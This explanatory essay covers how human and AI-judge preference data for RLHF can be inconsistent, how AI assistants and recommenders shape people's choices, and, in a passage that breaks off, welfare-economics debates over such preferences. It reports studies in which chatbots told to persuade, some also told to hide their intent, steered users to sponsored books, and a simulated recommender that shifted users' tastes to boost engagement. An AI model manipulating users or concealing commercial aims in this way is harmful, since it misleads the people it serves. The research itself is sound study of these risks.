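Suppose Ines takes a side job judging a chatbot's answers. She reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high numbers.

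Ines never gives a number herself, so the developer has to infer one from her choices, usually with the *Bradley–Terry model*. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that she picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

The probability that a person picks A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, and 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P. If A is one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 when Ines picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. Picking B pushes the two scores closer together.

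The formula treats choices as noisy signs of a real difference in quality. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that RLHF in practice also makes the stronger assumption that the scores would be the same with other annotators, wordings and contexts. That assumption includes procedure invariance, which failed when people chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

Suppose Ines rates answers A and B separately, giving A six points out of seven and B five, but picks B when she sees them together. Her ratings require *r*_A > *r*_B and her choice requires *r*_B > *r*_A, so no single pair of scores fits both. One such case could be a slip, which the formula allows for. Slips would be a less likely explanation if, over many similar pairs, she rated the A-type answer higher 80% of the time and picked the B-type answer 80% of the time.

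| Data used for training | Share favoring A | Fitted *r*_A − *r*_B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, converted to comparisons | 80% | 1.39 |
| Direct choices | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both in equal numbers | 50% | 0 |

The mixed data give A and B equal scores, as if Ines didn't care which answer she got. The developer would get the same result from a crowd in which half the people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, or from people who have no opinion and click at random.

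### Ratings and choices in the same data

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early test of this problem in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had 13 people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and 13 others choose between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. They combined three people's judgments per item, turned the ratings into rankings and compared these with the direct choices for 500 pairs. For people, the rankings and choices disagreed in 58% of comparisons according to the paper's text and 59.4% according to its detailed table. The text appears to have swapped the figures for people and for GPT-3.5, an AI model that did the same tasks.

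Most of these disagreements were not reversals.

| Human ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties in both | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method only | 45.0% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% |

A tie under only one method is weak evidence of a conflict, because two answers of slightly different quality can easily get the same whole-number rating. Still, the agreement is low. If the ratings and choices had been unrelated but had the same overall shares of ties and wins, they would have agreed on about 33% of pairs and favored opposite answers on 20%.

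Different people gave the ratings and made the choices, so the 14.2% doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's choices matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Ratings and choices agreed 63.1% of the time under the same scoring rule. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore account for much of the 58%, although a comparison involving a single person should be noisier than one between two groups of three.

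In a further test, people saw both answers together but rated each from 1 to 7. The resulting rankings disagreed with those from answers rated separately in 58% of cases, even though the scale was the same. Joint and separate evaluation could draw attention to different qualities, but random variation could also explain the disagreement. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how often two sets of separate ratings disagree with each other.

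The method had its clearest effect after training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model, and people compared the picks with answers from a reference model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the original model's win rate.

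| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Training on choices looked twice as good when people judged the results by choosing, but no better when they judged by rating. A developer who used only one method of judging would not have seen this difference.

### AI models as judges

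Developers increasingly use language models in place of human judges to produce training data and to compare finished models. An AI judge can rate and choose without getting tired, but its answers, like those of human judges, depend on how it is asked.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that four AI judges had already compared and rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style without changing its facts (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*). The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score at least 85% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons. Direct comparison seems to make the judges treat a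 small difference in style as a difference in quality, much as side-by-side viewing made people overestimate how much 80 more copies of a poetry book would matter to them.

Irrelevant details may have little effect on single scores partly because these scores also fail to reflect many relevant details. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 AI judges and found that at least one in five single scores differed from the score the same judge gave most often. On a five-point scale, one judge gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher score than the other answer only about half the time, and another did so 17% of the time.

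*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring and choosing within the same judge, which wasn't possible with Bansal's human data. One model's five-point scores conflicted with its choices in 23.3% of pairs, counting pairs that only one method tied. The conflicts fell to 14.9% with a finer scale and averaging over the scores the model might have given. So at least a third of the apparent inconsistency came from the coarse scale. The rest could reflect a real difference between scoring and choosing.

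### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

These studies assume that annotators have some opinion to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalyze two public datasets and argue that developers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine people's answers.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with 21 language models. Participants rated the models' answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that it wouldn't act as an anchor. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100.

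Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. But only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, the person may have thought one answer to the question was better than the other.

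They then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the question, answer and model were all the same, and sorted these into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A model greets a user who wrote "Hello" and offers to help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A model stays neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement problem | 4 | A model repeats the user's message word for word | 47, 1 |
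| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A model agrees that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

We can't infer from these numbers how common each type is in feedback data, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases by judgment, based partly on the kind of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, under "no opinion." This result follows largely from how they sorted the cases, although they see it as support for their categories.

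It is still useful to distinguish having no opinion from constructing one. When people with no opinion answer because someone asked, researchers call the answer a *non-attitude*. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question were only weakly related from one interview to the next. A person who constructs a preference has something relevant in mind, such as wanting an AI system to be both fair and direct, but gives more weight to whichever consideration comes up first. Her score therefore partly reflects her values, unlike the score of someone with no opinion.

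Two different scores can't show which of these happened. An experimenter could learn more by varying a relevant cue, such as a reminder that neutral answers can be evasive, and an irrelevant one, such as where the slider starts. Someone weighing real considerations should respond mainly to the reminder, while someone with no opinion might respond to either cue.

The greeting also shows that a person can have a preference without having a definite score in mind. The annotator who gave it 10, 50 and 100 would presumably choose it over an insult every time. She may not know how good a greeting has to be to count as "Perfect," just as Hsee's students didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether such answers are acceptable, or leaving them out of the training data.

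PRISM's design allows another explanation. After the first message in a conversation, people rated two answers from the same model side by side, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeated ratings as coming from separate occasions. Short answers could easily have been identical, and some people may have moved the two sliders apart because they assumed the answers had to differ.

### The verdicts that flipped

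According to the paper, removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Each person rated each prompt only once, so "inconsistent" here does not mean giving the same prompt two different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings within a theme varied about as much as ratings of unrelated prompts, which they interpret as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

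But the prompts in PluriHarms range by design from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose Ines rates five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, from least to most dangerous, and her ratings for other themes are equally spread out. Her ratio is about 1, even if she would give exactly the same ratings next week. Someone who rates every privacy request between 85 and 95 without reading closely gets a much lower ratio if his ratings for other themes vary. A high ratio can therefore reflect careful distinctions rather than inconsistency.

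The source of the 18.6% is also unclear. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the half with low ratios, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the other half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, but the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. Removing half the annotators at random would probably flip some close verdicts too.

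The more robust finding is that the half with low ratios rated the prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the half with high ratios. Dropping the people with high ratios would therefore make the training data stricter, whether or not the data became more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Noise, averages and attention

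Better statistical models can solve only some of these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can add terms to the Bradley–Terry model for careless annotators or ambiguous items, and that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. But they argue that the remedy depends on the type of answer. A developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but should ask a better question if the person constructed a preference. A richer model also can't settle a conflict between methods. It can estimate how far ratings and choices differ, but someone still has to decide which shows what people want.

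Averaging over many judges works if their errors cancel out. PluriHarms contains one case where the errors canceled out and another where they may not have. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words.

| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
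| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

More than a fifth of people changed their rating a lot between the two app prompts, but in both directions, so the averages barely differed. With the reactor prompts, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding more annotators wouldn't remove that gap. The gap might not be a bias, however, because only one researcher decided that the prompts were equivalent, and annotators may have seen a difference between ignoring alarms and suppressing an automatic shutdown.

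How much the remaining errors matter depends partly on which pairs they affect. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that AI judges' inconsistencies often involve answers of similar quality, which matter least for working out an overall ranking. But Wu found that close calls matter a great deal for training, where reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed a reward model's signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This was an extreme test, since people who can't decide would get only about half of the close calls wrong.

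Wu had to reverse between one-sixth and one-third of all labels, chosen at random, to halve the average gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. At a 10% error rate, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who tracked only that share might not notice the problem.

Inattention might explain why annotators gave a high score to a model that only repeated the user's words, and possibly the greeting result too, since a bored annotator and one with no opinion would behave alike. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and wording.

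In Wu's experiment on *choice blindness*, fifty annotators chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices on a new page. In 200 cases, the page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Annotators did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. It is hard to tell whether they had weak preferences or had forgotten two unfamiliar texts and trusted the page. Some explanations still matched the original choice, which suggests that those annotators had a reason for it and remembered the reason better than the text.

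### Training that still depends on value judgments

Developers now train many skills with *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic check instead of a person's opinion. For example, a program can test whether code runs or whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Training on these tasks doesn't require knowing whether a person had a preference before seeing the options.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation in 2026. No automatic test can determine whether a neutral answer about abortion is balanced or evasive, how much risk justifies refusing a request, or how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user. Value judgments also shape the written principles that some developers use for training and the harm ratings people give when they try to provoke bad behavior. Using an AI judge still requires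 human judgment, because someone has to choose its criteria and decide whether its verdicts are acceptable. People are also most likely to construct their answers to value questions like these when asked, rather than report preferences they already had.

### Checking feedback before using it

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests treating human feedback as survey answers. It cites evidence that annotators who know they are training a system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it a norm. Survey researchers have long used consistency checks, and Ghafouri and colleagues adapt several of them for feedback data.

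| Check | What a large change suggests |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same item later | No opinion, a weak one, or carelessness |
| Reword the item without changing its meaning | A preference constructed from the wording |
| Swap the order of two answers | A shortcut, such as picking the first acceptable answer |
| Ask about several items that involve the same value | No coherent position on that value |

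The cheapest version repeats 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people are less likely to remember their first answer. Each person needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 20% to 30% of items after a week or two and interviewing some annotators about how they understood the task.

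Interviews matter because an annotator can pass every consistency check while interpreting the question differently from everyone else. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, their disagreement looks like a difference in values, but clearer instructions might remove it.

It would also help to have the same people rate some answers singly and choose between them in pairs, which would show how many of Bansal's reversals occur within one person. Annotators should be able to say they are unsure, so that a developer can tell a missing opinion from a middling score. When a check shows that an answer is unstable, the developer can give it less weight or ask again in a better way before discarding the annotator, whose other answers may be stable.

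## AI systems that select the options people see

After developers train a chatbot on people's judgments, its answers present options to other people. When someone asks it what to buy, it picks a few products, orders them and describes them. Recommender systems on shopping and streaming sites do much the same. Such a system can affect a choice without arguing for any product, by leaving options out, ordering them, adding an inferior one, or supplying a number or standard to judge them by.

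Suppose Ines wants headphones for the train and would pay between €3 and €5 for each extra hour of battery life. A shop stocks three pairs.

| Headphones | Price | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| White | €80 | 20 hours |
| Gray | €120 | 30 hours |
| Black | €200 | 45 hours |

The gray pair costs €4 more than the white one for each extra hour, so she could reasonably buy either. The black pair costs €5.33 more than the gray one for each extra hour, which is more than she would pay, so she won't buy it while the gray pair is on the list.

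| What the assistant does | How this could change what Ines buys |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the gray pair | Compared with the white pair, the black one costs €4.80 per extra hour, so she may buy it |
| Lists the white pair first | She finds it good enough, stops reading and buys it |
| Adds a green pair at €135 with 28 hours | The gray pair is cheaper and lasts longer than the green one, so she buys the gray pair |
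| Mentions that a typical pair lasts 30 hours | Twenty hours now looks short, so she buys the gray pair |

Leaving out an option can change what someone chooses even if they have an exact trade-off rate. At €4.90 an hour, Ines would buy the gray pair from the full list and the black pair from the shortened one, though her preferences are the same in both cases. The order of the options can also affect her choice if she stops reading early. The green pair and the remark about typical headphones should matter only if her rate is unsettled or she learns something new from them.

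Omissions are hard to notice because a chatbot has no fixed list. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls the short list that a language model produces a *generated set*, and notes that its contents and order may vary when someone repeats the question. A chatbot can also select which questions to ask. If it asks Ines how much battery life matters but never mentions price, her answers cover only the advantage of the more expensive pairs. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) used a small simulation to isolate this kind of influence. Giving the assistant that asked the questions a mild commercial instruction changed none of the selections in 40 test cases, and the simulated users had fixed preferences, so the risk to real shoppers is unknown.

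### Predicted ratings as anchors

Many recommender systems show people a prediction of how much they will like an item. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this prediction affects people's own ratings. The researchers showed 206 people the same episode of a television comedy. They told most of them that a recommender system had predicted a rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, but they had made up both numbers.

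| When and how people saw the prediction | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after watching, so it probably affected how they decided on a rating rather than how they experienced the episode. The effect was small and not statistically significant when the system seemed unreliable, which suggests people treated the prediction partly as advice.

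In a second experiment with 197 people, the researchers showed the system's real prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5 points, lowered it by 1.5 points or hid it. People who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 points above the system's true prediction, and those who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts. On average, each point of shift moved people's ratings by 0.35 points.

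A system that learns from ratings influenced by its predictions will seem more accurate than it is. Suppose Ines would give a joke 3 points on her own, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If she moves 0.35 points toward the prediction, she rates the joke 3.35, and the system's measured error falls from 1 point to 0.65. The system then uses the 3.35 to predict what she will like next. Adomavicius and colleagues didn't test how far repeated predictions could shift someone's ratings.

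*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), the journal version of the study, describes the system's rating as an anchor for a "constructed preference." But a person's own rating can change without any change in what they would choose. What people would pay is a somewhat stronger test, because it involves a decision about money. In related experiments described in Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), each extra star in the recommendation raised what people would pay for a song by 10% to 15%.

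Part of the effect on ratings comes from compatibility, since the prediction and the rating are on the same scale. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing predictions as graphics biased people's ratings less than showing them as numbers, though no design they tried removed the bias completely.

### Shopping with an assistant

Several studies from 2026 examine people using AI assistants to choose products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a catalog of 5,495. The software randomly marked one in five of the books each person saw as sponsored, so people should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect.

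| How people searched | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

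Ordering alone had little effect. The share of sponsored choices on the search page was compatible with chance, and the share with the chatbot that only reordered the books was about 7 points above it. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a far larger effect, and labels did not significantly reduce it.

Even the persuasive chatbots relied partly on leaving things out, writing much longer descriptions of sponsored books than of the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot described the alternatives flatly or added caveats about them. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary these techniques experimentally, so they can't rule out that something else about some conversations led to both the techniques and the choice.

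An assistant can also narrow the options without a commercial motive. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had residents of New York and New Jersey choose from several thousand real events, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they picked. Some used ordinary filters, some a chatbot, and some filters with an AI search box. All three methods drew on the same catalog and returned the same results for the same query. The researchers used a random-price method, similar to the one in the keyboard experiment, to measure how much people valued their chosen event.

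People valued their choice about 22% more with the combined interface than with the chatbot alone, and the chatbot took 26% more time than either the filters or the combined interface. The researchers had instead expected the chatbot to do better than the filters. People looking for a particular artist or team did equally well with all three, so only those who were browsing did worse with the chatbot. Without a visible list of event types, they asked for what they assumed was available, which was sometimes too narrow and sometimes not in the catalog. They also tended to pick one of the first results. More advanced language models did not improve the outcome.

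Outside the laboratory, some people look up the products a chatbot names. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to 20 large online retailers. Among people who hadn't visited a store in the past week, 2.07 of every 100 answers naming a specific product there were followed by a visit to that product's page within a day. In the same people's earlier weeks, the figure was 0.02. On days when they opened any product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer, and 1.5% saw one from a similar answer given to someone else.

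Iannelli and Ai work for a company that sells services in this area. Their study was observational, so some shoppers may already have had the product in mind, although only 8% of the products they later viewed had come up earlier in their own messages. The data cover page visits, not purchases. They propose a better test, in which an assistant randomly picks which of several suitable products to name.

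### Changed choices and changed preferences

If Ines buys the black headphones because the assistant left out the gray pair, her choice has changed but her preference may not have. Her preference has changed if she now values battery life differently. An experimenter could tell these apart by randomly assigning people to use the assistant or see the full list, then testing both groups some weeks later without the assistant.

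| Later test | If the assistant changed only the choice | If it changed the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Choose again from all three headphones in random order | Both groups choose alike | The groups still differ |
| Choose between portable speakers that trade price against battery life | Both groups choose alike | People who used the assistant pay more, or less, for each extra hour |

The choice of speakers is a better test than a second choice of headphones, because people may stick with their headphones out of habit or because they now own them. A third group should receive the same facts about headphones without the assistant's selection. If this group's later choices match those of the assistant's users, the cause may be what both groups learned about batteries rather than the assistant's selection.

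In a different follow-up, Salvi and colleagues let people swap their book for $1, then told them which books the software had promoted and offered the swap again. Between 30% and 39% kept the book at first, with no significant difference between the five groups. After the explanation, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction.

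The test doesn't establish this, because it compares the book with a dollar rather than with the book the person would otherwise have chosen. If people thought many of the books were about equally good, the chatbot could have changed which one they chose without changing how many preferred the dollar. The catalog came from lists of readers' favorites, and most people gave up a book costing $7.40 on average for $1, so few can have wanted their particular book very much. Offering to swap the chosen book for an unpromoted one from the same search would have been more informative.

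*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a month-long experiment, came closer to measuring a change in preference, although it concerned emotional support and not products. Among people assigned to have personal conversations with an AI, the share who said they would want to discuss personal matters with one rose from 31.6% before the experiment to 43.2% after it. Among those assigned other topics, the share barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%. The personal conversations therefore seem to have affected what people wanted afterwards, perhaps by showing them what talking to an AI was like.

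Recommender systems may have an incentive to change users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this with simulated users whose preferences shifted in response to what they saw. One recommender optimized for engagement with the next item, and another for engagement over the long run. A third also optimized for long-run engagement, but its objective gave extra credit for items the users would have liked with their starting preferences, or with the preferences they would have developed by seeing random items.

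The table shows how well the chosen items matched each set of preferences. Higher scores mean a better match.

| Recommender | Users' current preferences | Their starting preferences | Their preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with extra credit | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement of the three, so a company that measured only engagement would have considered it the best. But the items users ended up choosing would have been worth nothing to them by their starting preferences. The recommender had shifted their tastes in a way that made their choices more predictable, which made the users easier to satisfy.

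Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the recommender could benefit from changing users' preferences, and the simulated users partly adopted whatever preferences were convenient. The results show that this incentive can exist, but not that real recommenders act on it. The researchers could check the users' true preferences only because they had written those preferences into the program. With real people, a company would have to infer them from clicks, using assumptions about how people choose.

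### When an agent makes the choice

Some AI systems, called *agents*, go further and choose on a person's behalf. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) examined whether this makes people's choices more like other people's, or makes each person's own choices less varied. For each of 1,000 Facebook users, they had GPT-4o choose one page from each of 50 pairs of pages the user already followed. The pages it chose were more popular than a random draw from the same pairs. The effect was small, and smaller when the model had a description of the user, but that description also made its choices less varied in topic.

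A random draw is a demanding standard for variety, because people with consistent tastes might also choose pages that are less varied than random ones. The second study avoided this problem by having 348 people choose 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 movies, books or podcasts, and then having AI agents choose from the same lists.

| Agent | Distinctiveness compared with people's own choices | Variety compared with people's own choices |
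|---|---|---|
| Knew nothing about the person | Much lower | Somewhat higher |
| Had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history | Higher | Same spread across genres, slightly lower by another measure |

Neither agent in this experiment reduced both distinctiveness and diversity, contrary to the paper's subtitle. Most personalized agents also failed to give more unusual selections to people whose own choices were more unusual. Those that knew a person's earlier choices of the same kind were better at this, but they narrowed the selection more.

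In the same experiment, people could choose from all 150 items, whether the items appeared in random order, in an order chosen by ChatGPT, or in a personalized order. The order barely affected how distinctive or varied their choices were, but it could still have changed which items they chose.

AI agents can also be sensitive to the order and presentation of options. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 language models choose between two products on a shopping site, in more than 80,000 trials. Sometimes the researchers added a *nudge*, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people made the same kinds of choices. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

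| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher customer rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the first product it saw. More capable models relied heavily on ratings, and on price when the ratings were equal. Larger differences in price or rating had little further effect. These models seem to have followed a simple rule, such as picking the higher-rated product, without using a trade-off rate. Newer models may behave differently.

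Nudges had the largest effects when Cherep and colleagues made both price and rating equal. An expert's recommendation is a sensible way to choose between otherwise similar products, so this result is less worrying than it looks. In the main experiments, the models also had no information about what the user wanted. When the researchers added a sentence such as "The user is on a tight budget", the models largely followed that priority over everything else. If Ines tells such an agent that battery life matters, it might buy the black pair at a price per hour she would never have accepted.

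### What a neutral menu could mean

Nobody can compare 5,495 books, so some selection is unavoidable, and it often helps. Filters also select options, and people who used them to find events valued their choices more than people who relied on the chatbot did. A recommendation can also introduce people to something they would like but would never have searched for. Anyone who objects to how a system selects options therefore needs some idea of what a neutral selection would be.

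For someone with a settled rate, a menu could count as neutral if it leads to the same choice as careful study of the whole catalog. For someone with a range of rates, a neutral menu could be one that includes every option that is best at some rate in that range. For Ines, those options are the white and gray headphones. Including them may still not be enough to make the menu neutral. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyzes a market in which an assistant knows what each consumer values and shows the best two products. Even when the assistant ranks the best product first, the second can change how the consumer sees the choice and cause a harmful switch.

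If Ines had no relevant preference beforehand, neither definition applies. Carroll and colleagues use random selection as a stand-in for having no recommender. But random items also changed their simulated users' preferences, in a different direction from the other recommenders. Random selection also gives more influence to whoever supplies the most items. If 90 of a shop's 100 headphones are expensive, most random menus will make expensive headphones look normal.

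Salvi's experiment suggests a definition of a neutral menu that doesn't depend on anyone's earlier preferences. A menu is neutral toward a feature, such as sponsorship or position, if randomly reassigning that feature doesn't change how often people choose the options that have it. In the experiment, the software assigned sponsorship at random, so sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and any reliable departure from 20% must come from how the system treated them.

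By this standard, the search page was close to neutral toward sponsorship, while the persuasive chatbot was far from neutral. A shop could test whether the order of its headphones affects what people choose by shuffling the list for different customers. But the test covers only one feature at a time, and it can't detect that a product is missing from every version of the menu. A neutral menu can also be useless, as a list of five random books would be for most readers.

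### Rules on ranking and display

European Union law already covers some of these practices. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and very large platforms and search engines must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Consumer law requires search services to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher ranking. The Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms, designated as gatekeepers, from favoring their own products in rankings. The European Commission has announced plans for a Digital Fairness Act, which would address manipulative design and personalization.

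These rules fit a ranked list better than a conversation. It isn't clear that a chatbot answering one person at a time counts as an online platform. A version without profiling still has to put some option first, and Ines wouldn't learn from a disclosure about paid ranking that the gray pair is missing. Salvi's results also suggest that labels offer little protection when the chatbot that applies them is also trying to persuade.

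The EU's AI Act instead prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this leads them to decisions they would not otherwise have made and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A disappointing e-book would hardly count as significant harm. It is also hard to say what Ines would otherwise have decided if she had no settled preference.

A randomized experiment can answer that question for a group even when nobody can answer it for Ines. Since 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book and 20% would have done so without promotion, at least 41 of every 100 people would have chosen a different book without it. Regulators would probably need the assistant's provider to run such an experiment, because stores see little of the assistant's influence. Iannelli and Ai found that when people visited a store after an assistant had recommended it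 or one of its products, 89% of the visits carried no sign of the assistant's link.

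## Whether a preference made during a choice has authority

A randomized experiment can show that a chatbot changed which book people chose, but it can't show that they chose a worse one. If they had no settled preference beforehand, it is hard to say what "worse" would mean. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much others should respect a choice when the preference behind it came from the way someone presented the options.

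Suppose an agency has two job offers for Ines that differ only in pay and free time.

| Job | Salary | Days off per year |
|---|---|---|
| Salary job | €45,000 | 25 |
| Vacation job | €40,000 | 45 |

The vacation job offers 20 more days off for €5,000 less, so it is better if a day off is worth more than €250 to her. She takes whichever job the agency shows her first. That job becomes her starting point, and she dwells on what she would lose by giving it up. By varying the salaries, the agency finds that she values a day off at €200 when she sees the salary job first and at €450 when she sees the vacation job first.

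If the agency lists the most suitable job first, Ines can reasonably take the order as a hint, much as McKenzie and colleagues think people learn from menus. But if she knows the agency chose the order by tossing a coin, she learns nothing about the jobs from it.

Ines's preference between the two jobs changes with the order of the offers. This means she can't always be better off with the job she prefers if the order has no effect on which job is better for her. Both beliefs are natural, but at least one of them must be false. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies which belief economists keep as the main difference between their approaches to the problem. Some keep the idea that a person's good doesn't depend on context, and others keep the idea that people's own choices settle what is good for them.

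### Recovering what she would want without error

*Preference purification* means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, trace the approach through much of behavioral economics, including the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. Sunstein and Thaler want to make people better off "as judged by themselves." They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

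This works well when people can be wrong about a fact. If Ines misread 45 days as 35, she would want the agency to correct her. Infante and colleagues likewise accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more for the same electricity.

Purifying a trade-off is harder. Suppose an analyst assumes that Ines has a true value *v* for a day off, but gives every loss *λ* times the weight of an equal gain. After seeing the salary job first, she treats the pay cut as a loss, so she will give up at most *v*/*λ* euros for a day off. After seeing the vacation job first, she treats the days as a loss and wants at least *λv* euros for each. The agency's figures then imply

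*v*/*λ* = 200 and *λv* = 450

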